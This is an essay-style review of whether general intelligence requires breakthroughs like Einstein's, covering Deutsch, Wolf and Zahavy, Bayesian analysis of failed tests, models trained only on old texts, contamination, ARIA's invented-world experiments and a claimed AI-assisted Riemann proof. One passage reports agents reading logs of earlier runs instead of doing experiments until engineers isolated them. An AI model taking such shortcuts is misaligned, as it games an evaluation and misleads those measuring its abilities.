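Deutsch, who rejects standard tests for AGI, argues that an AGI must be free to refuse the task. He told Pinker that if someone asked him to solve an open problem in physics, he might return after a year with a solution, no solution, or the news that the problem is insoluble. This freedom makes his own requirement, the ability to create explanations, hard to apply to machines, because a system that has the ability may still make no discovery. He would have to look for that ability in smaller things, such as how a system learns an unfamiliar task.

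### One mind or a kind of mind

Hassabis and Deutsch both make claims about a kind of mind, but readers often take these as claims about each individual. The demanding version requires every general intelligence to be able to make a breakthrough itself, while the weaker version requires only that it belong to a kind of mind that can. A retired bus driver with no interest in science fails the demanding version but meets the weaker one, because people with the same kind of brain have transformed physics.

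The weaker requirement has to refer to what a kind could do, rather than to what it has done. Otherwise, people alive in 10,000 BC either were not generally intelligent or became so thousands of years after they died, when someone wrote down a theory of motion. But it is much harder to show what a kind could do if none of its members has done it yet.

It is also unclear which AI systems count as the same kind. A kind could be all copies of one model, all models from one company, or all large language models. If GPT-6 Astra is the same kind of system as the internal OpenAI model that found the Navier–Stokes proof, perhaps Astra shares the credit, much as the bus driver shares the credit for Einstein's work. But a tiny language model that can barely add two numbers may have the same basic design as the largest ones, and nobody would call it generally intelligent because a larger model had proved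 a theorem. So belonging to the right kind can't be enough, and the individual must also show broad ability of its own.

Belonging to such a kind may not even be necessary. If everyone on a planet were exactly as able as the median human adult, they could still run farms and hospitals, raise children, argue about politics and learn new jobs when old ones disappeared. It would be strange to say they lacked general intelligence because they had no Einstein. They might eventually reach relativity through small improvements over thousands of years. If so, they would meet the weaker requirement, but only a test of a whole society over a very long time could confirm that.

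### Wolf's good students

Thomas Wolf thinks breakthroughs require a different talent, which current AI training does little to encourage. In *The Einstein AI model*, he draws on his own career. He was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and he went from a top French engineering school to a doctorate, where he was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher. If something wasn't in a book, he couldn't invent it, "unless it was a rather useless variation of a known theory". He suspects that being good at school was part of the problem, because it had taught him to work out what the examiners wanted.

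Wolf argues that discoverers ask questions no one else has thought of or dared to ask, whereas good students answer questions, so people are wrong to imagine Einstein, as they usually do, as a good student scaled up. Copernicus, as Wolf puts it, went against his entire training dataset. Wolf sees language models as very obedient students, and the hard tests that companies use to rank them consist of questions with known answers. To change his mind, he would want to see an AI do something like open up a new area of research by connecting two unrelated fields of mathematics, rather than just produce a proof more elegant than any mathematician's.

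Some of Wolf's historical examples are weaker than they look. Einstein did fail the entrance exam for the Swiss polytechnic on his first attempt, but he took it about two years early and did well in mathematics and physics. Wolf also describes CRISPR gene editing as a new use for something biologists had understood as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they found the DNA repeats in 1987 and demonstrated their role in immunity only in 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier reported their gene-editing method in 2012. CRISPR gene editing therefore looks more like the product of a fast-moving field than the answer to a lone question that everyone had missed for 25 years.

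The larger difficulty is that Wolf's story supports the objection to breakthrough tests. By his own account he could not make original discoveries, yet he earned a doctorate and helped found a major AI company. If he is right about himself, a person can have high general intelligence without a talent for discovery. His essay replies to predictions that AI will compress a century of science into a decade, and gives reasons to doubt them. Whether those predictions are right is a separate question from whether a machine is generally intelligent.

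A modest version of Wolf's requirement, that a general intelligence must be able to ask useful questions, is more plausible. Ordinary people do this all the time. A plumber asks when the noise started, and a new employee asks why everyone fills in the same form twice. A system that never questioned anything, and accepted every false assumption in its instructions, would lack an ability that most adults have. But a tester can check for this ability in an afternoon, without requiring the system to make a scientific breakthrough.

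### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models can't perform abduction, which is guessing an explanation for what you see. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes his terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used a bag of beans to distinguish abduction from deduction and induction. If you know that all the beans in a bag are white and that a handful came from the bag, you can deduce that the handful is white. If you know only that several handfuls came from the bag and were all white, you can infer by induction that all its beans are white. If you know that all the bag's beans are white and find some white beans on the table, you may guess by abduction that they came from the bag. That guess explains what you see but may be wrong, since the beans could have come from somewhere else.

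Zahavy also uses the word for inventing an entirely new rule, which is the jump he has in mind. His case study is general relativity, which he thinks induction could not have produced because there was hardly anything to learn from. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity match to about one part in a billion, just as Newton's physics assumed. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet, Vulcan. Machine learning works by reducing errors, and a system trained to fit these measurements would have had almost no error to reduce, so training would not have pushed it toward a new account of space and time.

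Zahavy is more optimistic about deduction. He thinks a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to give Newton's law for weak gravity. But Zahavy argues that an AI could not have given Einstein the idea he started from, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, because Einstein reached it by imagining bodily sensations, which a system trained on text doesn't have. To address this, Zahavy proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and see what happens.

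Zahavy offers an argument and a historical case but no experiment on a model. His point about missing errors applies well to a program that fits curves to measurements, but Einstein was responding to a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while Maxwell's electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy thinks an AI could find such a contradiction in the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. His case therefore depends on the next step, which is choosing new assumptions that remove the conflict.

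Bodily experience may have helped Einstein, but it plainly wasn't enough. Every physicist in 1907 had a body and had fallen at some time, yet only Einstein drew the conclusion. Jules Verne had imagined weightless space travellers decades earlier, but he thought they would float only at the point where the pulls of the Earth and the Moon balance. Written descriptions of falling might also have given a machine the same starting point.

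Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, although he believes mathematics needs its own kind of jump. The new mathematics that AI systems produced later in 2026 is therefore relevant to his general claim about jumps but not to his claim about bodies.

Even if Zahavy is right about language models, his argument doesn't show that breakthroughs are necessary for general intelligence. People use abduction whenever they work out why a floor is wet or a friend is silent, and they also invent small new rules. Zahavy cites ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of this kind of reasoning. If abduction is essential to general intelligence, solving a puzzle that ordinary people can solve is a fairer test of it than developing a theory that took Einstein eight years.

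The writer Ian Leslie draws a conclusion from Zahavy's paper that counts even more strongly against requiring a breakthrough. In *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, Leslie (2026) argues that Einstein was not obviously more intelligent than Max Planck or Niels Bohr, but had insight driven by a deep conviction that nature is unified. Michael Faraday's discovery of the electromagnetic field came partly from a religious belief of the same sort. Leslie can't prove the comparison, since nobody has reliable intelligence scores for these men. But if this kind of insight depends on stubborn conviction as much as on intelligence, a breakthrough test partly measures temperament.

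### Should an AI that has read everything do better?

Another defence of breakthrough tests is that ordinary people, who would fail them, are the wrong comparison. No person has read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature, whereas a large language model has trained on a great deal of it. Wolf complained in his essay that models with all of humanity's knowledge in memory had not produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. On this view, a system with that much information should discover things that a well-read person would miss.

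Reading widely and patiently comparing papers can lead to a new medical idea without Einstein's talent. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist with no medical training, noticed that one group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers didn't cite each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support.

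An AI that had read both and could never make such a connection would therefore be missing something. But Swanson's discovery was modest, and relativity required much more. The physicists of 1905 had all read Maxwell, but the existing ideas about time seemed too obvious to question, and more reading would have given them more examples of the same ideas. Wolf's account of his schooling suggests that absorbing a lot of accepted knowledge can make it harder to doubt. If so, an AI's enormous reading helps it connect facts but may make it worse at overturning accepted ideas.

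The argument also changes what the test is for. Someone who passes a French exam after ten years in Paris has probably shown less talent for languages than someone who passes after ten weeks, but both speak French. Extra reading and computing time similarly affect what we can infer about an AI's underlying ability from its results. They change how much we should learn from a failure, but not the definition of general intelligence.

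### What a failed test tells us

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that some AI is generally intelligent. We give it a breakthrough test, and it fails. Assume for simplicity that a system without general intelligence would always fail. If p is the share of general intelligences that would pass, the new probability is

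(1 − p) / (2 − p).

All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Share of general intelligences that would pass | Probability that the AI is generally intelligent, after it fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 49.9999975% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 33.3% |
| 9 in 10 | 9.1% |
| 99 in 100 | 1.0% |

If only one general intelligence in ten million would pass a test, an AI's failure is almost no evidence against its being generally intelligent, because we would expect it to fail either way. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that the AI is generally intelligent, even a million failures on separate and unrelated problems would only lower that to about 47.5 per cent. If half of general intelligences would pass, a single failure lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 33, which is a real change but doesn't come close to settling the question. Failure can come close to ruling out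 general intelligence only on a test that nearly every general intelligence would pass, and discovering relativity is not such a test for people.

The figure of one in ten million is a plausible guess for humans. Wolf estimates one or two paradigm shifts a year. Two a year for fifty years is 100, and if ten people deserve credit for each, that is 1,000 people, or one for every eight million of the eight billion people alive today. But this counts only those who succeeded, and most people never had the training or the wish to try. The share who would succeed if they devoted their lives to physics must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

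Advocates of the knowledge argument want to move the AI down the table. They could say that we should picture general intelligences with an AI's reading and computing time, and that perhaps half of them would pass. That might be reasonable if an AI did the equivalent of thousands of years of work on one problem. But no person has ever had those advantages, so there is no record from which to estimate the share. Someone who considers Einstein's talent rare and separate from general intelligence will choose a tiny share, while someone who considers it ordinary intelligence with enough time will choose a large one, so they can reasonably draw different conclusions when the same AI fails the test.

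Repeated tests help only if they are different from each other. With a pass rate of one half, failures on five independent problems would reduce the probability that a system is generally intelligent to about 3 per cent. Five runs of one model on the same problem add much less, like one student taking the same exam five times. Failure is also weaker evidence if a system without general intelligence can sometimes pass, for example by searching through millions of formulas. If a tenth of such systems would pass while half of general intelligences would, one failure leaves the probability at about 36 per cent instead of 33.

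Deutsch would object to the whole calculation. In Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, he disputes the doctrine that it is always rational to express beliefs as probabilities, and he told Pinker that it makes no sense to give probabilities to facts we simply don't know. Pinker thought that putting numbers on beliefs can discipline them. The table doesn't depend on which of them is right, because it only shows how much the conclusion varies with an assumption people rarely state.

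Deutsch suggests looking for an explanation instead, which is good practical advice when an AI fails a test. An AI that failed the Einstein test might have noticed the conflict between Newton's and Maxwell's theories, tried several sensible ways to resolve it and given up, as many able physicists did. Or it might have lost track of its notation on the second page and kept contradicting itself. The second failure would be much stronger evidence against general intelligence, and the examiners could tell the two apart by reading the AI's working.

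## What happened when AI was asked to rediscover known physics?

By early December 2026, nobody had reported an AI that worked out relativity from older knowledge alone. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the most direct attempt, using a language model trained only on text written before 1900. The model produced a few suggestive sentences about light but otherwise failed. AI agents have done better at finding the laws of invented worlds, whose designers decide what there is to discover. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret because the people who set the problems know the answers and can unintentionally give them away.

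### BACON and Kepler's third law

Programs were rediscovering physical laws long before language models existed. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON. BACON took a table of measurements and looked for a combination of them that stayed constant. It divided one quantity by another if they rose together, and multiplied them if one rose while the other fell.

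These two rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D, in multiples of the Earth's distance) to the time it takes to complete an orbit (P, in years).

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
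| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D by D/P and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two ratios and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people had done the hard part of BACON's work beforehand. BACON wasn't given the formula for Kepler's third law, but people who already knew the law gave it a column of distances and a column of orbital periods. Kepler started with Tycho Brahe's records of where the planets appeared in the sky, which didn't include their distances from the Sun. To calculate those distances, he had to accept that the planets go round the Sun. He then had to suspect that distance and period were the quantities worth comparing, having earlier looked for the pattern in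 a set of nested geometric solids.

Later programs of this kind have the same weakness. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI Feynman, which recovered equations from the well-known textbook *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Its designers also supplied the relevant variables.

### Language models that stop in the past

A language model trained on old books has to pick out the relevant facts from millions of pages of prose instead of getting them in a table. Hla called his model Machina Mirabilis, a play on *annus mirabilis*, the usual name for Einstein's 1905. It has about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text. Hla then described observations to it and asked for explanations, hoping it would come up with quantum theory and both theories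 of relativity.

One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. According to 张, whose article draws on a feature by Philip Ball in *Nature*, Hla's model once suggested that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses.

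This resembles Einstein's idea, but packets alone don't explain the observations. Einstein gave each packet an energy of hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant Max Planck introduced in 1900. An electron loses some energy, W, in escaping the metal, so it leaves with at most hν − W, however bright the light is. Experimenters later confirmed this formula. The model never developed its pulses into anything comparable. It may not have come up with the pulses itself, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles and nineteenth-century physics books discuss his theory at length. 张 reports that in most of its answers, the model imitated the language of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

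Hla also gave the model the thought experiment in which a person in a closed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. This was a very large hint, because it expresses the insight that Einstein reached in 1907 and that Tom Zahavy thinks a language model can't reach by itself. The model couldn't build on the insight even after being given it.

However, Einstein took eight more years after 1907 to reach general relativity, even though he already had special relativity. Shalyt and colleagues describe Machina Mirabilis as an attempt at Hassabis's test, which has a 1911 cutoff. But Hla's version is much harder, because a model trained only on data from before 1900 has to reach general relativity without the physics that Einstein and others published in the following decade.

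*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, whose training data stops at the end of 1930. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose 1930 because United States copyright had expired on works up to that date. Physicists had worked out general relativity and the basics of quantum mechanics by then, so talkie can't be used for the Einstein test. The researchers propose later ideas as targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

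So far, Levine and colleagues have reported an easier experiment. They showed models with the 1930 cutoff a few programs in Python, which dates from 1991, and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web. Every success was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts the model could also have changed that one character by luck.

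Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation as talkie. It did better than talkie on standard tests, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half of the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans of old pages and the mix of subjects explain much of the remaining difference. If they are right, a model trained on old text may fail at physics partly because its training data is poor.

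Both models are also small. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter per token. If each model went through its text once, Machina Mirabilis took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to train and talkie about 2 × 10²². OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, and it usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. Machina Mirabilis was trained with less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's computation, so its failure to find relativity is very weak evidence of what a model of modern size could do with the same books.

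That larger model may be impossible to build. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The supply shrinks as the cutoff moves back, and only a small part of what remains is physics. Repeating text helps for a few rounds of training, but then the gains fade. Machine-written text could make up the shortfall, but it would have to come from a modern model, which has been trained on text that covers relativity.

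### What was already in print

A model with a 1901 cutoff could find most of the equations of special relativity in its training data. In 1889 George FitzGerald explained the Michelson–Morley result by suggesting that moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. In 1895 Hendrik Lorentz introduced a "local time" for moving bodies, which he regarded as a mathematical device. Henri Poincaré asked in 1898 what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. Joseph Larmor's *Aether and Matter*, published in 1900, contained, in nearly final form, the equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. The model would not find Einstein's interpretation of the equations, since none of these men gave up the ether.

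By 1911 much more was available. Hermann Minkowski had shown in 1908 that space and time can be treated as a single four-dimensional spacetime. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time t and the distance x between two events, but they all agree on the value of

s² = c²t² − x²

where c is the speed of light. General relativity keeps this formula for very small regions, but over larger ones it lets the coefficients vary with the matter nearby. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the necessary calculus in 1900, and Einstein's principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent had been in print since 1907. What a model would have to add is the idea that gravity is the curvature of Minkowski's spacetime, along with the equations that give the amount of curvature.

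This assumes that the model's training data contains the right papers. Most of them were in German, and an English collection like talkie's would include only scattered reports of them. The exact cutoff date matters too. *‘Stunningly beautiful and amazingly simple’* (Christie's, 2026) describes a letter to Michele Besso in which Einstein outlined his new theory on 26 March 1912, less than three months after a cutoff at the end of 1911. Letters are also awkward to place before or after a cutoff, because physicists of the time couldn't read Einstein's private post, and the printed editions came out decades later with notes by editors who knew how his work had turned out.

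### Grading with starlight and Mercury

A grader could use two numbers to tell how far a model had gone beyond the physics of 1911. One is the angle by which the Sun's gravity bends starlight that passes close to its edge. If G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, Einstein's 1911 paper gives

2GM / (c²R)

and the finished theory gives exactly twice as much. Einstein printed the values as 0.83 and 1.7 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The 1911 calculation took account only of gravity's effect on time, and the curvature of space contributes the other half. A model that answered 0.83 might have copied the paper, while 1.7 would suggest that it had found the curvature. No one had measured the effect by 1911, so the model couldn't look up the correct value.

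The other number is the drift of Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round, and after allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers had 43 arcseconds per century left over. General relativity predicts a drift per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds, and with 415 orbits in a century the total is 43.

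Mercury's orbit is weaker evidence than the bending of starlight because Simon Newcomb had published the figure of 43 arcseconds per century in 1882. A model could recall it and adjust a theory to fit. Asaph Hall did roughly that in 1894 by proposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. Paul Gerber published the right formula in 1898, but physicists later rejected his derivation. A grader should give credit for 43 only if it follows from the theory without a constant chosen to fit it.

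The two numbers are more useful together because rival theories of the period give different pairs. The starlight values below use modern measurements of the Sun, so they are slightly higher than Einstein's printed figures.

| Theory | Bending of starlight (arcseconds) | Extra drift of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds per century) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's gravity, with light as particles | 0.88 | 0 |
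| Einstein, 1911 | 0.88 | No prediction |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 0.88 | 18 |
| Gunnar Nordström, 1913 | 0 | −7 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 1.75 | 43 |

A model whose theory gave 0.88 and 18 would have got as far as Einstein did in 1913. That would be remarkable, though the ACM protocol would count it as a failure. If the theory gave 0.88 and 43, the model probably fitted it to Mercury's orbit.

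A model could also get 1.75 and 43 from leaked modern text, since nearly every popular account of relativity mentions them. The grader could guard against this by asking for the orbital drift of an invented planet, which appears in no book, and for a derivation that uses only assumptions the model has stated. Neither precaution would help if the model had learned the equations from a modern source.

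### How later knowledge gets in

Levine and colleagues write that models like theirs are free of contamination by construction, but their own example shows how difficult this is in practice. When they asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his New Deal laws, with the wrong year for two of them. Such leaks can be hard to spot because imperfectly recalled facts look much like guesses. 张 adds that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, and attributes this to wrongly dated documents and material mixed in during digitisation.

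*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces the model TypewriterLM, measures leakage in two ways, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One is to ask the model about events after its cutoff, where a correct answer suggests a leak. The other is to measure surprisal, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words it is shown. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should have higher surprisal than descriptions of earlier events, and on the whole they do. But a modern AI model selected the events and scored the answers, so the test favours events that are still famous. The paper also warns that a correct answer about an event before the cutoff may come from a later source, such as a modern history book.

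That warning applies to physics. A modern account of the Michelson–Morley experiment describes an event from 1887, but it almost always explains how Einstein interpreted the result.

The cutoff is also less exact than its date suggests. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose training data is supposed to stop at 1840. Its makers tested it on later annals that cover the years before and after 1840. Surprisal rose gradually, starting before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the training data end in 1820, and those of the next reign weren't compiled until 1856. Surprisal also rose for other models trained on old texts, including one whose training data contained the annals, so a rise doesn't prove that the training data contains nothing later than the cutoff.

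Physics textbooks also lag behind discoveries. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have read thousands of pages about the ether for each page about Minkowski. It might know the physics of 1895 much better than the physics of 1910, and its failure would then partly reflect which texts were available.

Tests based on famous events could also miss the most important kind of leak, a modern explanation of the physics. A preface of 1,000 tokens could easily hold a clear summary of general relativity. It would be only one part in 22 million of Hla's library, so it would have no visible effect on a model's average surprisal at twentieth-century events. Models usually learn little from a passage that appears once in their training data, but popular prefaces appear in many copies. Searching the library for telltale phrases, such as "curved spacetime", would be a better check.

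People can leak the answer as well. Hla's prompt about the lift did so openly. A subtler leak occurs when someone reads hundreds of rambling answers and publishes the one about pulses of light, which they recognise as promising only because they know about photons. A physicist in 1899 would have had no reason to single it out. It would be fairer to have the model choose its best answer before any human reads the rest.

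Graders can also be too harsh. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors. The other problems were in the tests themselves, including ambiguous definitions and faulty reference answers. After corrections, scores as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. An unfamiliar theory written in the vocabulary of 1911 would be much harder to mark than these ordinary questions with known answers, and a grader might reject a correct version because it didn't look like Einstein's.

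### Disguised discoveries and invented worlds

Some researchers use a modern model but reword the problem. *AInstein*, a 2025 framework by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's technical vocabulary. The model has to reconstruct the solution, and removing familiar terms is meant to stop it from reciting what it has memorised.

Disguising a known discovery as a puzzle is far cheaper than training a model on old books, but the model still knows the physics. For example, a puzzle might describe two travellers who always measure the same speed for a signal, and ask what must be true of their clocks. Any current model would recognise special relativity immediately. A more obscure discovery would be harder to recognise, but whoever writes the puzzle still decides which facts to include, just as BACON's programmers chose the columns. A success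 may only show that the model recognised the discovery. A failure is more informative than it was with Hla's model, because a modern model has read the answer and reasons far better.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, tested an AI on invented laws so that it could not rely on memorised answers. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that make experiments turn out quite differently than they would on Earth. Albert, the system that explores these worlds, is a team of language-model agents with three to six simulated instruments. One agent makes the first measurements. Another proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a third picks an experiment, and a fourth runs it. The cycle repeats until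 Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

The best models found many of the rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert discovered all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics, and some of those rules were not found by any model. ARIA published these results in June 2026 and reported a large improvement over the previous six months.

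The scoring was generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a world would appear to solve it about 70 per cent of the time. Wrong rules carried no penalty, so a long list of guesses could do well, although partly correct rules earned nothing. AI models counted the correct rules, and people checked many of the results.

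Leakage occurred even in a world with no history. In early runs, agents that could see the logs of previous attempts sometimes read them instead of doing experiments, so ARIA's engineers had to isolate the runs from each other. They also keep the rules secret so that future models aren't trained on them, but this means outsiders can't judge how strange the rules are.

Albert's results are good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat laws they have already read. They are weaker evidence about Einstein's kind of discovery. Albert's agents start with the information that there are hidden laws, and somebody has already chosen instruments that can reveal them. The agents can also run experiments at any time. Einstein had to decide that the puzzle lay in the meaning of time, which hardly anyone thought needed investigating, and no one could run the decisive experiments for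 him.

A different experiment with simulated worlds shows that a system can make good predictions without finding the law behind them. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many imaginary solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that they hoped it would discover the law of gravity. The model learned something about the planets' motion, but when they examined the forces it implied, they found a different, incorrect law for each solar system instead of the one law Newton found for all of them.

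### Has AI gone through physics backwards?

According to Shalyt and colleagues, AI's most prominent contributions to physics increasingly predict well without revealing the underlying laws. They divide the history of physics into three broad stages. First, ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, without any mathematical law of motion. Kepler and others then found equations that fitted the data but didn't explain it. Finally, physicists such as Newton, Maxwell and Einstein started from general principles and derived the equations from them.

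They argue that AI has moved in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON produced explicit equations, as Kepler did. The best-known recent systems, including AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, predict extremely well but don't produce equations a physicist could read, which makes them more like the Mayan calendar than Newton's laws. If the trend continues, AI may become superb at prediction without ever proposing a serious theory of quantum gravity.

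They attribute this to incentives rather than a law of nature, since accurate predictions are useful immediately and large neural networks with plenty of data tend to beat systems that rely on human theories. They also admit the history is untidy. Kepler believed he was finding physical causes, and Maxwell first derived his equations from an imaginary machinery of spinning vortices, which he later abandoned.

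Even with these qualifications, the comparison is less striking than it sounds. AI has been through only two of the three stages, and two stages in reverse order are weak evidence of a trend. BACON also rediscovered equations that were already known, while AlphaFold predicted protein structures that nobody had determined. Moving from exercises to real problems was progress, even if the output became harder to understand. Language models, which can write out their reasoning and manipulate equations, don't fit neatly into either stage.

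More usefully, they separate three kinds of discovery: a new solution or prediction, a new equation or law, and a new principle or mathematical framework, such as general relativity. They found AI examples of the first two and put a question mark in the table for the third. They blame the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work rather than a lack of creativity, because a computer can generate any number of strange ideas. Physicists rarely write down how they judge ideas, so a language model has little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

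They suggest giving AI systems algebra software for trying out provisional principles, deriving their consequences and discarding those that contradict each other or the data. This would help with a theory like Einstein's, which he built largely from requirements of consistency. But they accept that some subjects may have no simple law to find. In protein folding, for instance, accurate prediction without explanation might be the best anyone can do.

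Besides helping to decide whether a machine counts as generally intelligent, rediscovery tests could help explain why it makes no breakthroughs. An AI that never produces a new theory of gravity might lack the ability, or the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or impossible to test. Shalyt and colleagues propose using invented worlds and historical cutoffs to tell these explanations apart. If AI systems could reliably find simple laws in both settings but still found nothing comparable about the real universe, the obstacle might be the remaining physics rather than the systems' ability.

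## What have AI systems discovered that people had not?

When an AI system solves an unsolved problem, it cannot have learned the answer from its training data, because no one knew the answer. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several such problems in mathematics, including the most famous one. In physics they became very good at calculation, but by early December they had not produced a new theory that physicists accept.

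### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody can predict the next prime number from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes are on average. The Riemann hypothesis says that the true count never strays far from that prediction, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the usual estimate is too high by only 38,263. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is always less than

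√x · ln x / (8π)

once x is above 2,657. At a trillion this limit is about 1.1 million. A proof of the hypothesis makes the limit certain even for numbers far too large for any computer to count up to.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which for values of s above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points, including −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is ½. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", so a proof of the hypothesis would confirm them all.

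On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" often refers to a wider family of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

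Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note's timeline covers just under six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", so one of the starting points came from a rival company.

Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution, meaning that its first several derivatives are zero there too. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

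Alpöge describes the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's. The difficulty was that whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a derivative, and so none to multiplicity. According to his note, Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

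Alpöge takes some of the credit for the strategy. He writes that he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and that he guided them to the right setting to try this in. Then Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", with tens of suggestions as surprising as the length of the chain. This is the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Maier adds that Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. The proof would be just as valid even if he misjudged the division of credit.

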